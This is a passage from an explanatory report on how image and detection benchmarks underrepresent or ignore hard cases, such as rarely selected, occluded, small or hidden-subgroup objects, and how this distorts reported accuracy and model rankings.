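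Dividing test data into smaller groups covers more possible failures, but each group has fewer examples, and the lowest of many noisy scores may be low by chance. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, includes a test on online comments that mention particular identities, scored by worst-group accuracy. Its developers tripled the size of the test set to measure the groups more accurately, and left out comments about psychiatric or mental illness because they had too little data. They noted that models seemed to do better on that group, so leaving it out probably did not affect the result. In general, though, the groups too small to score may well include the one where a model does worst.

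Wrong labels can distort a worst-slice score more than an average score, because a small slice has few correct labels to dilute them. In Waterbirds, three species of landbird are labeled "waterbird". Two training methods had higher worst-group accuracy on a version of the test that was meant to be harder, which *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) attributes to this mislabeling.

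A model can also improve on its worst group while its precision falls. If it misses many blond men, it can find more of them by answering "blond" more readily, but it will mislabel more people with dark hair. Yang and colleagues found this kind of trade-off between worst-group accuracy and the precision of the worst class, and they recommend reporting both.

Some evaluators use a score between the average and the minimum. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* starts with equal weights for all groups, then lets the weights shift by a limited amount, δ, in the direction that lowers the score the most. For standard training on Waterbirds, the score fell from 88.09% with equal weights to 84.31% at δ = 0.05 and 76.65% at δ = 0.5, compared with 70.65% for the worst group alone. A small δ keeps every group in the score, but the evaluator must decide how large a shift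 in the proportions is plausible.

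## Why do image test sets contain so few hard images?

Most steps in building an image test set favour objects that people recognise quickly, so difficult photographs often never enter it. Weighting the remaining images differently cannot make up for the missing ones.

### From the photographer to the test set

ImageNet, for many years the standard benchmark for classifying photographs, has a thousand classes, including "throne". *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's makers filled a class like this. They searched sites such as Flickr for candidates, paid workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to pick out the pictures that showed a throne, and kept those that a "convincing majority" of workers picked.

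Hard images probably first drop out when people take photographs and choose which ones to upload. People who photograph a throne tend to center it in the frame, and they have little reason to upload a shot with a tour group standing in front of it. Image searches then depend largely on the words attached to a picture, and if a throne is half hidden behind banquet guests, the caption is more likely to mention the banquet. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, notes that ImageNet pictures often show a single object from close up, whereas detection datasets show several objects, often smaller ones.

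Annotation can also filter out hard images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's whole process to build a second test set, ImageNetV2. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidates with a definition of the class, and clicked on every picture that fitted it. The instructions, taken from ImageNet, told workers to ignore occlusion and clutter, so a half-hidden throne was eligible. But workers can miss a half-hidden throne, and they work fast. When Engstrom and colleagues reran the task, they paid 20 to 23 cents per grid and aimed for $9 to $12 an hour, which implies one to two seconds per picture.

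A majority rule magnifies small differences in how recognisable pictures are. Suppose a picture enters a test set if at least 7 of 10 workers click on it. All the candidates show the object. Each worker has a 95% chance of recognising each of 1,000 easy pictures, a 60% chance for each of 1,000 middling ones and a 40% chance for each of 1,000 hard ones. On average, 999 easy, 382 middling and 55 hard pictures enter the test set. The share of hard pictures falls from a third of the candidates to less than 4% of the test set.

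The rule discards pictures that few workers selected because the clicks are the main evidence that a label is right. Engstrom and colleagues point out that some of the pictures no worker selected do seem to have the wrong label. But a correctly labeled picture can also get few clicks because it is difficult, so the rule discards hard pictures along with mislabeled ones.

### Agreement as a difficulty setting

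Recht and colleagues call the share of workers who click on a picture its selection frequency. To see how much selection frequency matters, they built three test sets of ten pictures per class from the same Flickr candidates and removed wrong labels by hand.

| How they chose the pictures | Mean selection frequency | Change in mean accuracy from the original ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of ImageNet's own pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
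| At random among those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed the average accuracy by 14 points. That is about as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet, an early network, and a few tuned to match it.

The result in the first row was puzzling because the new pictures were supposed to be as recognisable as the originals. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures must be slightly harder. Years of competition might have tuned the models to the old test pictures, but such tuning would normally make the better models lose more accuracy than the others. They lost slightly less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

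Engstrom and colleagues found that this happened because Recht's team had estimated each selection frequency from only about ten workers, which made the estimates noisy. Many of the Flickr candidates were mediocre, and some of these got a high count by luck. ImageNet's pictures had already passed one selection, so a high count for them was more likely to be accurate. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins and two-headed coins ten times each. A fair coin that happens to land heads every time looks just like a two-headed one.

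They also give a simple model of the effect. Let the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the Flickr candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which leans higher, in ImageNet. If n workers judge each picture, matching on their counts produces a mixture of the two:

n / (n + α + β) × Beta(α + 1, β) + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × Beta(α, β)

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, only 10/14 (71%) of the matched set follows the ImageNet distribution. The other 29% is no better than the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the share that follows the ImageNet distribution rises to 91%.

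The real data showed the same bias. Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 judgments per picture and measured a mean selection frequency of 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht's team had estimated a slightly higher frequency for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for this difference and the remaining noise, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. So a gap of less than 5 points in selection frequency accounted for about 8 points of accuracy. Two test sets built by the same rule can differ in difficulty because one had fewer annotators per picture.

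Selection frequency is still a poor measure of how hard a picture is for people. Recht and colleagues also replicated CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images, and found that people did about equally well on the original and new images, even on those that were hardest for models. People who can look for as long as they like get most pictures right, so their errors reveal little about which pictures took effort.

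### Minimum viewing time

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, limited how long people could look at each picture. They used 100 pictures from each of 50 classes of household object, such as bananas, padlocks and umbrellas. Half of the pictures came from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet. ObjectNet's makers had tried to remove the habits of web photographers by asking Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects with a phone app, varying the background, the angle and the object's position. When ObjectNet came out in 2019, models scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet.

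In each trial, a participant looked at a cross for half a second and then saw one picture for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. The five short displays left no time to move the eyes. A scrambled version of the picture followed at once to interrupt further visual processing. The participant then chose among the 50 class names without a time limit, so guessing would be right 2% of the time. Seven people saw each picture at each of the six durations, and nobody saw the same picture twice. After the researchers removed faulty pictures, they had 200,382 judgments from 2,647 people on 4,771 pictures.

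A picture's minimum viewing time (MVT) is the shortest display time at which most participants named the object correctly. The researchers also plotted the distribution of difficulty on a finer scale, the number of wrong answers out of 42. ImageNet and ObjectNet were both heavily skewed towards easy pictures, and the researchers estimate that slightly under 90% of a benchmark score comes from pictures that are easy for people. A pilot on 340 pictures from COCO gave a similar result. ObjectNet was much harder than ImageNet for the models, but barely harder for people.

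The models did worse as the MVT rose. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and of the study's largest version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

| MVT of the pictures | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ObjectNet | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 94.4 | 80.3 | 98.1 | 96.6 |
| 50 ms | 95.5 | 79.7 | 96.9 | 94.2 |
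| 100 ms | 85.2 | 62.9 | 91.5 | 91.1 |
| 150 ms | 84.7 | 53.3 | 92.6 | 85.2 |
| 250 ms | 79.6 | 44.8 | 89.2 | 80.5 |
| 10 s | 64.7 | 27.0 | 73.9 | 70.1 |

ResNet-50's overall accuracy of 87.1% on the ImageNet pictures obscures the fact that it got a third of the hardest ones wrong. The accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet also grew with difficulty. ResNet-50 scored 14 points lower on ObjectNet for the easiest pictures and 38 points lower for the hardest, while CLIP's gap grew only from 1.5 to about 4 points. Larger versions of most other models improved mostly on easy pictures. However, the comparison may overstate CLIP's advantage, because the researchers had given every other model extra training on ImageNet pictures of the 50 classes, which could have made those models more dependent on ImageNet's style.

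For comparison with the models, 12 people judged 200 of the pictures in a laboratory. With ten seconds to look, they were almost always right, even on the hardest pictures. By the definition of MVT, most people get those hardest pictures wrong when they see them for only a quarter of a second, so the models fell short of people who had time to look around.

### What the viewing times leave out

The figure of nearly 90% depends on where one draws the line between easy and hard. The durations also jump from 250 milliseconds to 10 seconds, so a picture that takes a third of a second to recognise is grouped with one that takes eight seconds. With only seven people per duration, an object that 60% of all viewers would recognise still has a 29% chance of being recognised by fewer than four of the seven. At 17 milliseconds, participants at home did about twice as well as those in the laboratory,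 probably because slow screens showed the picture for longer than intended.

More seriously, the study filtered its own pictures. For ObjectNet, the researchers chose only photographs in which the object was "centered and clear" after cropping, and they later removed some pictures because nobody could have recognised them. It is therefore less surprising that people found ObjectNet as easy as ImageNet. Borji looked through more than 18,000 ObjectNet photographs and found a tennis racket, a shovel and a tray that he thought extremely difficult for people to recognise. He also found many objects partly covered by the hand that held them, and some wrong labels, although the photographers presumably knew what the objects were.

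It is also unclear why some pictures take longer to recognize. The researchers thought these pictures looked less typical of their class and were more often blurred, badly lit or partly covered. But MVT showed no clear relation to the labels in ImageNet-X, which record factors such as pose and lighting for ImageNet pictures. In every MVT group, fewer than 1% of the labelled pictures were marked as having another object blocking the view. An ImageNet score is therefore very weak evidence of how well a model recognizes heavily hidden objects, however the evaluator sorts the pictures.

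Finally, Mayo and colleagues cropped every picture to a square around the object so that people would not have to look for it. Car keys on a crowded desk may take several seconds to find but only an instant to recognise in close-up, and MVT measures only the time needed to recognise them. Because the pictures were cropped and showed household objects, the results are also little evidence of how hard it is to see a pedestrian at the edge of a street scene.

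### Searching a cluttered picture

An earlier study, *How hard can it be?* (Ionescu, Alexe and colleagues, 2017), measured the difficulty of pictures without removing the clutter. It used all 11,540 training and validation pictures in the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. An annotator read a question such as "Is there a dog in the next image?", looked at the whole picture and pressed a button on reaching a decision. The picture then vanished and the annotator answered yes or no. For each picture, three people answered a question about an object it contained and three answered a question about an object it didn't. The difficulty score was the average response time, adjusted for each annotator's usual speed, with a penalty if anyone answered wrongly.

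Individual annotators agreed with the group average on the order of nearly four in five pairs of pictures. The researchers then compared difficulty with properties of the pictures, using Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

| Property of the picture | Kendall's τ with search difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of different classes | 0.33 |
| Number of objects | 0.32 |
| Distance of the objects from the centre | 0.29 |
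| Average area of the objects | −0.28 |
| Number of occluded objects | 0.26 |
| All seven properties tested, combined | 0.36 |

Search took longer when a picture contained many small, scattered objects of different kinds. Cropping removes most of these difficulties. The correlations with search time are modest, and Ionescu and colleagues think occlusion would have predicted it better if occlusion had been less rare in VOC.

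The study's quality checks may have removed some difficult searches. The researchers discarded any response that took longer than 20 seconds and excluded annotators who got fewer than 90% of the answers right. These are sensible ways to catch people who are distracted or guessing, but very hard images also produce slow or wrong answers.

Clutter is hard for models too. A neural network of the time had an average precision of 92.5% for birds, the class that people found fastest, and 60.7% for potted plants, the slowest. Borji measured the effect more directly on ObjectNet by drawing a box around each object and running six classifiers on only the boxed areas. The classifiers scored 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole photographs. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. But his whole-photograph scores were lower than those in the original ObjectNet paper, and measured against the paper's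 scores, the gain was only about 10 to 15 points. Part of ObjectNet's difficulty comes from asking for one label when a picture contains several things, but even with the boxes, accuracy remained far below that on ImageNet.

### Results for newer models

The gap between easy and hard pictures has narrowed since then, at least for some tasks. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models that describe pictures, from a 2017 captioning program to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 of 2025. The test used 100 random pictures from COCO and 100 film frames of complicated social situations, such as a woman looking back while people flee a fire. Twenty people described each picture, and 50 others voted for the best description, which became the standard. The study scored the remaining descriptions, by people and models,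 on how close they were to the standard in meaning.

On COCO, the four older models' descriptions were about as good as the worst human ones, but on the film frames they were clearly worse. The five newer models' descriptions were close to the best human ones on both sets. The newer models did equally well on 100 private pictures that had never been online, so they probably hadn't just memorised the films. The older models also missed significantly more objects in the film frames than in COCO, while the newer ones missed very few in either.

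That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted misses differently for the two generations. An older model missed an object if it neither mentioned it nor drew a box around it. When a newer model left an object out, the researchers asked a follow-up question that showed it where to look, such as whether the person next to a wall was holding anything, and counted a miss only if the model still could not see the object. Objects also counted only if they appeared in the winning human description, so missing one that the human writer had overlooked was not recorded as an error. And the assistants who picked the film frames were looking for complicated behaviour, which need not involve objects that are hard to see.

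*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports a less favourable result on a task that depends on small details. Participants counted the legs of animals in ordinary pictures and in pictures edited to show an unusual number. Across both kinds, their accuracy was 72% when they had a fifth of a second to look and 97% when they had two seconds. On the edited pictures alone, people reached 94% with longer viewing, while the models averaged 2%. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Counting legs is also a different task from recognising an animal. Neither this study nor Murlidaran and Eckstein's used the pictures that Mayo and colleagues had timed, so neither shows how much models have improved since CLIP on the ones people needed longest to recognise.

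## How do scoring rules favour large, unoccluded objects?

Even if a test set includes a hard object, that object may not affect the score. Many detection benchmarks ignore labelled objects that are too small, too heavily occluded or partly outside the picture, counting them as neither found nor missed.

### How an object drops out of the score

Benchmarks differ in the details, but software that scores pedestrian detectors generally works like this:

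1. It applies the benchmark's limits to the labelled pedestrians and divides them into counted and ignored ones.
2. It matches the detector's boxes to the counted pedestrians in the usual way, starting with the most confident box. Each match is a true positive.
3. If a box fits no counted pedestrian but does fit an ignored one, the software discards the box.
4. Any other box is a false positive.
5. A counted pedestrian left without a box is a miss. An ignored pedestrian left without a box has no effect.

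Annotators can also mark whole regions to ignore, such as a dense crowd. For these regions, the scoring software usually checks how much of the predicted box lies inside the region, because one person's box would have a very low IoU with a region that holds twenty people.

Suppose that the test images show 100 pedestrians. The rules count 60 of them and ignore 25 who are heavily occluded and 15 who are small. A detector finds 54, 8 and 3 of them:

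| | Pedestrians | Found | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | 60 | 54 | 6 | 10% |
| Ignored, heavily occluded | 25 | 8 | 17 | 68% |
| Ignored, small | 15 | 3 | 12 | 80% |
| All | 100 | 65 | 35 | 35% |

The detector's reported miss rate is 10%, but its full miss rate, which includes the 40 ignored pedestrians, is 35%. If the next version found all 40, the full rate would fall to 6%, and if it found none of them, the full rate would rise to 46%. The reported rate would stay at 10% in either case.

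Step 3 prevents detectors from being penalised for finding more than the rules require. If the benchmark deleted the labels of the 40 ignored pedestrians, the 11 boxes around them would become false positives, and the detector would score better without them. KITTI, a driving benchmark from 2012, once had a similar fault. According to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the benchmark's own page, the software applied the minimum height for each difficulty category to the labelled objects but not to the detectors' boxes. In the Easy category, boxes 25 to 39 pixels high therefore counted as false positives. Since April 2017 the software has discarded every box below the minimum height, so a small box around a litter bin does not lower the detector's score either.

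### What the benchmarks leave out

KITTI has three difficulty categories, each with its own limits. Truncation is the share of an object that lies outside the picture.

| | Minimum height of the box | Maximum occlusion | Maximum truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 pixels | fully visible | 15% |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | partly occluded | 30% |
| Hard | 25 pixels | difficult to see | 50% |

KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. Its difficulty categories are nested, so an easy object also meets the limits for Hard. The Hard score therefore averages over both easy and hard objects, and good results on the easy ones can hide failures on the rest. KITTI ranks detectors by their Moderate results and gives the Hard results only for reference.

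The Caltech benchmark consists of video from a car in Los Angeles. Tesema, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Channel Based Pedestrian Detection*, describe its usual test, the "Reasonable" subset, as the standard in almost all research on pedestrian detection. It covers pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. The "Heavy" subset covers those of the same height who are 36% to 80% hidden. CityPersons, a set of street pictures taken mostly in German cities, has almost the same subsets. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Imagine the Unseen*, give the number of pedestrians in each:

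| | Images | Reasonable | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech, test set | 4,024 | 1,014 | 273 |
| CityPersons, validation set | 500 | 1,579 | 733 |

These counts leave out many people. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) reports 3,938 labelled people in the same 500 images, so the usual score covers 40% of them. Another 19% are in the Heavy subset, and 41% are in neither. Some of that 41% are cyclists, seated people or people in unusual postures, who make up about 17% of the whole dataset. If the validation set has the same mix, roughly 950 pedestrians are in neither subset because they are too short in the picture or more than 80% hidden.

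The occlusion levels are estimates. For CityPersons, annotators drew a line from the top of the head to the point between the feet, guessing the position of any part they could not see. Software turned the line into a full-body box with a fixed ratio of width to height, then compared the area of this box with the area of the smallest box around the visible parts. If a lamp post hides the middle third of a pedestrian but leaves both sides in view, the visible box is as wide as the body, so the calculated occlusion is zero or close to it.

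The names of occlusion levels also vary in meaning across datasets. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) compares the definitions in several of them. A pedestrian who is 38% hidden has heavy occlusion in CityPersons but low occlusion in EuroCity Persons, a larger European dataset. KITTI doesn't use percentages, and its annotators choose among three descriptions instead.

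Three other widely used benchmarks have rules of their own:

- **PASCAL VOC.** Annotators flag an object as "difficult" if it is hard to recognise, for instance because only the surroundings reveal what it is. The scoring software ignores flagged objects. The 4,528 people in the VOC 2007 test set are only those without the flag.
- **COCO.** An object is small if its area is below 32 × 32 pixels, medium up to 96 × 96 and large above that. All three sizes count towards the main AP. COCO also reports an AP for each size, and to compute the one for small objects, the software temporarily ignores the medium and large ones.
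- **Waymo Open Dataset.** In the 3D test, an object belongs to Level 2 if it has five or fewer lidar points or if annotators marked it as hard. The Level 1 score leaves these objects out, and the Level 2 score covers both levels. An object with no lidar points counts in neither.

The ignoring rule can also isolate hard cases, as COCO's treatment of small objects shows. A benchmark that ignores heavily hidden pedestrians in one score can just as easily report a second score for those pedestrians alone, by ignoring everyone else.

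### Log-average miss rate

Pedestrian benchmarks usually summarise results with the log-average miss rate instead of AP. TU Delft, which hosts EuroCity Persons, defines its two ingredients at a given confidence threshold:

miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)

false positives per image = FP / number of images

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but adds false positives. Evaluators read off the miss rate at nine points, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 false positive per image, and take the geometric mean:

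log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9]

On the 500 validation images of CityPersons, the nine points range from 5 to 500 false positives. Lower scores are better. Three points with miss rates of 40%, 20% and 10% would give a score of 20%, slightly below their ordinary average of 23.3%.

This measure is better than AP for comparing slices, because AP penalises small groups. It counts false positives per image, and the number of images is the same for every slice. If a detector scores 8% on the Reasonable subset and 32% on the Heavy subset, the difference is not merely because the Heavy subset has fewer people.

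### The effect of occlusion

In *Pedestrian Detection* (2011), Dollár, Wojek and colleagues tested sixteen detectors on six datasets and called the results for low resolution and partial occlusion "disappointing". A year later, Hoiem and colleagues found much the same for other objects. Neural networks improved the results, but detectors still did worse on low-resolution and partly occluded objects.

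Gilroy and colleagues measured the effect in seven neural networks trained on COCO. In ordinary street pictures, hidden pedestrians are often also distant or badly lit, so the researchers built a test set to isolate occlusion. It has 820 pedestrians in 724 images, with at least 55 in each band from 0–9% to 90–99% occlusion. Some were standing behind something when the picture was taken, and the researchers pasted objects over others. To estimate how much of each body was visible, they used software that locates body parts, together with a rule doctors use to estimate the area of burns.

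All seven detectors did worse as occlusion increased. The share of pedestrians found generally started to fall markedly once more than half of the body was hidden, though for RetinaNet the fall started at about 30% occlusion. SSD and SSDlite still found a very high share at 60% occlusion, but they produced about 100 times as many false positives as Faster R-CNN. For one partly hidden pedestrian, SSD returned 84 boxes, and the one correct box had a confidence of about 20%.

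CenterNet had the highest AP for pedestrians up to 80% hidden, and Mask R-CNN had the highest beyond that. The Heavy subsets of Caltech and CityPersons stop at 80%, so they would not show this change in ranking. However, an occlusion band can contain as few as 55 people, so small differences between detectors mean little.

The occlusion level also doesn't indicate which part of the body is hidden. In *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd*, Lu and Ma (2019) trained five detectors on CityPersons, each to recognise pedestrians from a different region of the body, with all regions equal in area. On the Heavy subset, the detector that relied on the head and shoulders had a miss rate of 56.5%, compared with 82.8% for the one that relied on the lower body, perhaps partly because legs are often hidden in the training pictures. Gilroy and colleagues, however, found that detection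 declined with occlusion whether or not the head was visible, so a visible head helps but doesn't cancel the effect of occlusion.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues compared many detectors on the CityPersons test set. The table below gives the detectors' log-average miss rates in per cent. The "All" column adds pedestrians as short as 20 pixels and as little as 20% visible.

| Detector | Reasonable | Heavy | All |
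|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Faster R-CNN (2017) | 12.97 | 50.47 | 43.86 |
| HGPD | 10.17 | 38.65 | 38.24 |
| MGAN | 9.29 | 40.97 | 38.86 |
| FeatComp++ (2024) | 7.37 | 32.96 | 34.86 |

FeatComp++, the researchers' own detector, is designed to reconstruct the network's features for the hidden parts of a body from those of fully visible pedestrians. By the usual score it misses about one pedestrian in fourteen, but on the wider set it misses about one in three. The usual score also exaggerates the progress since 2017. The miss rate fell by 43% on the Reasonable subset, by 35% on the Heavy one and by only 21% on the wider set. The comparison leaves out detectors trained on additional datasets, and some of those detectors may do better.

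The ranking of detectors can also change between subsets. MGAN beats HGPD on the Reasonable subset but loses to it on the other two. On Caltech, F2DNet had a lower miss rate than OPL on the Reasonable subset (2.2% versus 5.2%) but a higher one on the Heavy subset (38.7% versus 30.1%). *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018), a survey, reports that Faster R-CNN led on the Reasonable subset of EuroCity Persons, but that the ranking was different for small or heavily occluded pedestrians.

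Newer results for cars on KITTI are much better. ViKIENet, from 2025, leads the benchmark's ranking, with an AP of 98.63% in the Easy category, 98.06% in Moderate and 93.21% in Hard. F-PointNet, from 2017, has 95.17% in Moderate and 85.42% in Hard. Detectors have therefore improved more in Hard than in Moderate, which decides the ranking and has little room left for improvement. Among the leading detectors, rank is now a poor guide to Hard results. LumiNet ranks 12th with 88.94% in Hard, while CasA++ ranks 68th with 94.28%, more than all but three of the detectors above it.

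Occlusion may still matter for cars despite these results. The Hard category includes all the easy cars, so the AP for the hard ones alone is presumably well below 93%, and no category includes cars less than 25 pixels high.

### The effect of size

Tesema and colleagues split the Caltech results by pedestrian height. Their detector, which combined features from a neural network with older hand-designed ones, missed 1.7% of pedestrians who were at least 80 pixels tall and 54.4% of those between 30 and 80 pixels. Its miss rate on the Reasonable subset was 9.5%. Compared with the simpler network it was built on, its miss rate was 36% lower for the tall group and 6% lower for the shorter one. The larger relative improvement was thus in the group that the simpler network already detected well.

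Small objects are harder to detect partly because of how these networks process an image. A network reduces the image to a coarse grid of features, and the detector summarises each candidate object in, for example, 7 × 7 cells. If neighbouring grid points are 16 pixels apart, an object must measure 112 × 112 pixels to fill those cells. A smaller one gives the classifier less detail. According to Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, most pedestrians in Caltech are about 80 pixels tall and 40 wide, so Faster R-CNN did badly with its default settings. They enlarged the images, made the grid finer, adjusted the sizes of the candidate boxes and changed two training details. The miss rate on the Reasonable subset fell from 21.0% to 10.3%, and 3.7 points of that came from enlarging the images.

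Faster R-CNN can also miss a small object before it tries to classify it. It first proposes about a thousand regions that might contain something, and the later stages cannot detect an object that none of these regions fits. Miller, Goode and colleagues, in *Why Object Detectors Fail*, traced the misses of one version to the stage where they occurred. That version missed 28.8% of the objects in COCO and 11.5% of those in PASCAL VOC. Proposal failures were more common in COCO, which the researchers attribute to its many small objects. In both datasets, though, most misses occurred because the network classified a suitable proposed region as background. The two datasets also contain different classes, so size cannot explain the whole gap.

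Objects that look small in a street scene are usually far away. X-ray images of luggage separate size from distance, because an item's size in the image does not depend on how far away it is. In *Seeing Through the Data*, Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues trained six detectors on three collections of baggage X-rays to find prohibited items. For every detector and collection, the missed items had a smaller median area than the items in the test set as a whole.

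One of the collections, PIDray, has separate test sets for bags with one prohibited item (easy), bags with several (hard) and bags in which someone had deliberately hidden the items. The mean AP was similar on the first two, but between 14 and 27 points lower on the hidden items than on the easy ones. The researchers single out bullets as difficult because they are so small. Size alone does not seem to explain the difficulty, because all six detectors had an AP of at least 89% for bullets in the easy set, above their average for all items, but only 21% to 51% in the hidden set.

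Guns showed the opposite pattern. Cascade R-CNN, one of the six detectors, had an AP of 16% for guns in the easy set and 66% in the hidden set. The most likely explanation is size. Based on calculations from the paper's table of sizes, guns in the easy set had more than twice the median area of those in the training set, while guns in the hidden set were about the same size as in training. A large object in plain view can therefore be hard to detect if the detector was trained on smaller ones.

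The IoU threshold further penalises small objects, even when they count towards the score. Suppose a detector places a box of the right size 4 pixels too far to the right. If the object is 100 pixels wide, the IoU is 96/104, or 0.92. If it is 20 pixels wide, the IoU is 16/24, or 0.67, and a small car on KITTI would count as missed. COCO averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, of which the larger box would pass nine and the smaller box four. The 4-pixel error would matter little if a car only needed to detect that something was in the road.

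### Should the excluded objects count?

The best argument for ignoring some objects is that nobody knows the right answer. On KITTI, people failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes in the Hard category, so even a perfect detector could not be expected to find more than 98%. The CityPersons annotators marked 35,016 people and 13,172 regions to ignore. Some of these regions contain groups in which the annotators could not tell individuals apart, or shapes that might be a person. Others contain mannequins, people on posters and reflections in shop windows. Counting a box around an uncertain shape as an error would sometimes penalise a correct detection.

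Heavy occlusion also makes it harder to score a detector fairly. If only a pedestrian's head and shoulders are visible, the annotator and the detector must both guess where the feet are. Suppose the two boxes have the same top edge, centre line and proportions, but the detector's box is only 70% as tall. The IoU is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so under a threshold of 0.5 the result counts as both a miss and a false positive, even though the detector has plainly found the pedestrian.

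This argument applies only to objects whose labels are uncertain, so it does not cover the 733 people in the Heavy subset of CityPersons, whose labels are good enough for researchers to publish scores on them. The usual score excludes these people because they are hard to detect, but a benchmark can report a separate score for them without treating their boxes as exact.

A limit in pixels is only a rough limit on distance, which weakens the second argument, that small objects are too far away to matter. An object's height in the picture is roughly the camera's focal length in pixels times the object's real height, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.8 metres tall drops below 50 pixels beyond 36 metres. A child 1.1 metres tall does so beyond 22 metres, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in 1.6 seconds. A 50-pixel limit therefore excludes children at distances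 where it still counts adults.

Opponents of exclusion can also point to a child stepping out from behind a parked car, though the strength of the example depends on how the child moves. A child who is 40 centimetres wide and runs out at 3 metres a second goes from hidden to 65% visible in less than a tenth of a second, during which the car travels just over a metre. The Reasonable subset would leave out very little of this event. But a child who stands between two parked cars, with only the head and shoulders above a bonnet, may look the same for several seconds. The car would have time to slow down if the detector found the child, but the usual score would not count the child in any of those frames. A detector that misses the child in one frame may well miss the same view in the next, so a high frame rate offers little protection.

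Pedestrians are often occluded. Gilroy and colleagues cite an analysis of the Caltech videos in which over 70% of pedestrians were occluded in at least one frame.

Objects excluded from testing can also be excluded from training. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele trained their CityPersons detectors only on the Reasonable subset, to match the test, and Lu and Ma describe this as common. Lu and Ma also trained on pedestrians who were up to 70% hidden, because they wanted their detector to work at various occlusion levels.

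## How are slices built from labels, metadata and expert review?

CityPersons has a separate score for heavily hidden pedestrians only because its annotators recorded how much of each person was visible. Most test sets lack labels for most of the properties that might matter. A collection of chest X-rays may have labels for which patients have a collapsed lung, but not for how large the collapse is or whether a doctor has treated it. To score the untreated cases separately, for example, an evaluator first has to work out which images show them.

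### Subgroups that the labels leave out

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) coined the term "hidden stratification" for the problem of a class containing unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs very differently. The class "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, some in the centre of the lung and some at its edge. A longer version with the same title, by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), adds experiments on ordinary photographs.

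The researchers tried three ways of finding such subgroups:

- **Schema completion.** An expert lists the important subclasses in advance and labels the test images accordingly. This covers only the subclasses that the expert thinks of, and a new treatment that changes how patients look on an X-ray can make the list out of date.
- **Error auditing.** An expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, then labels only the subclasses that seem suspicious. This takes less work, but the expert has to notice the pattern, and a very rare subgroup may not produce enough mistakes to form one.
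- **Algorithmic measurement.** A program sorts the images into groups, and an expert examines the groups with many errors.

The researchers first used schema completion on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs already labeled at two levels. Each of its 20 broad classes consists of five subclasses of equal size. They trained a network on the broad labels alone and then scored it on each subclass. The worst subclass could be more than 30 points below its broad class. Small groups always differ somewhat by chance, so they also shuffled the subclass labels within each broad class. This reduced the variance between subclasses by 66% on average, so chance explains only part of the differences.

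The researchers also used CIFAR-100 to create a weak subgroup on purpose. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training set, accuracy fell from 78% to 64% on dolphins, but only from 69% to 65% on marine mammals as a whole. Wrong labels had a similar effect. After they gave a quarter of the mountain pictures a wrong broad label, accuracy fell from 90% to 73% on mountains and from 87% to 82% on their broad class.

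### Hip fractures and collapsed lungs

The first medical results came from a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Its AUROC was 0.994, close to perfect. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, labelled the fractures by location and appearance, and the researchers computed the network's sensitivity (recall) on each group.

| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
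| All | 643 | 0.981 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |
| Cervical (in the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 0.911 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.996 |

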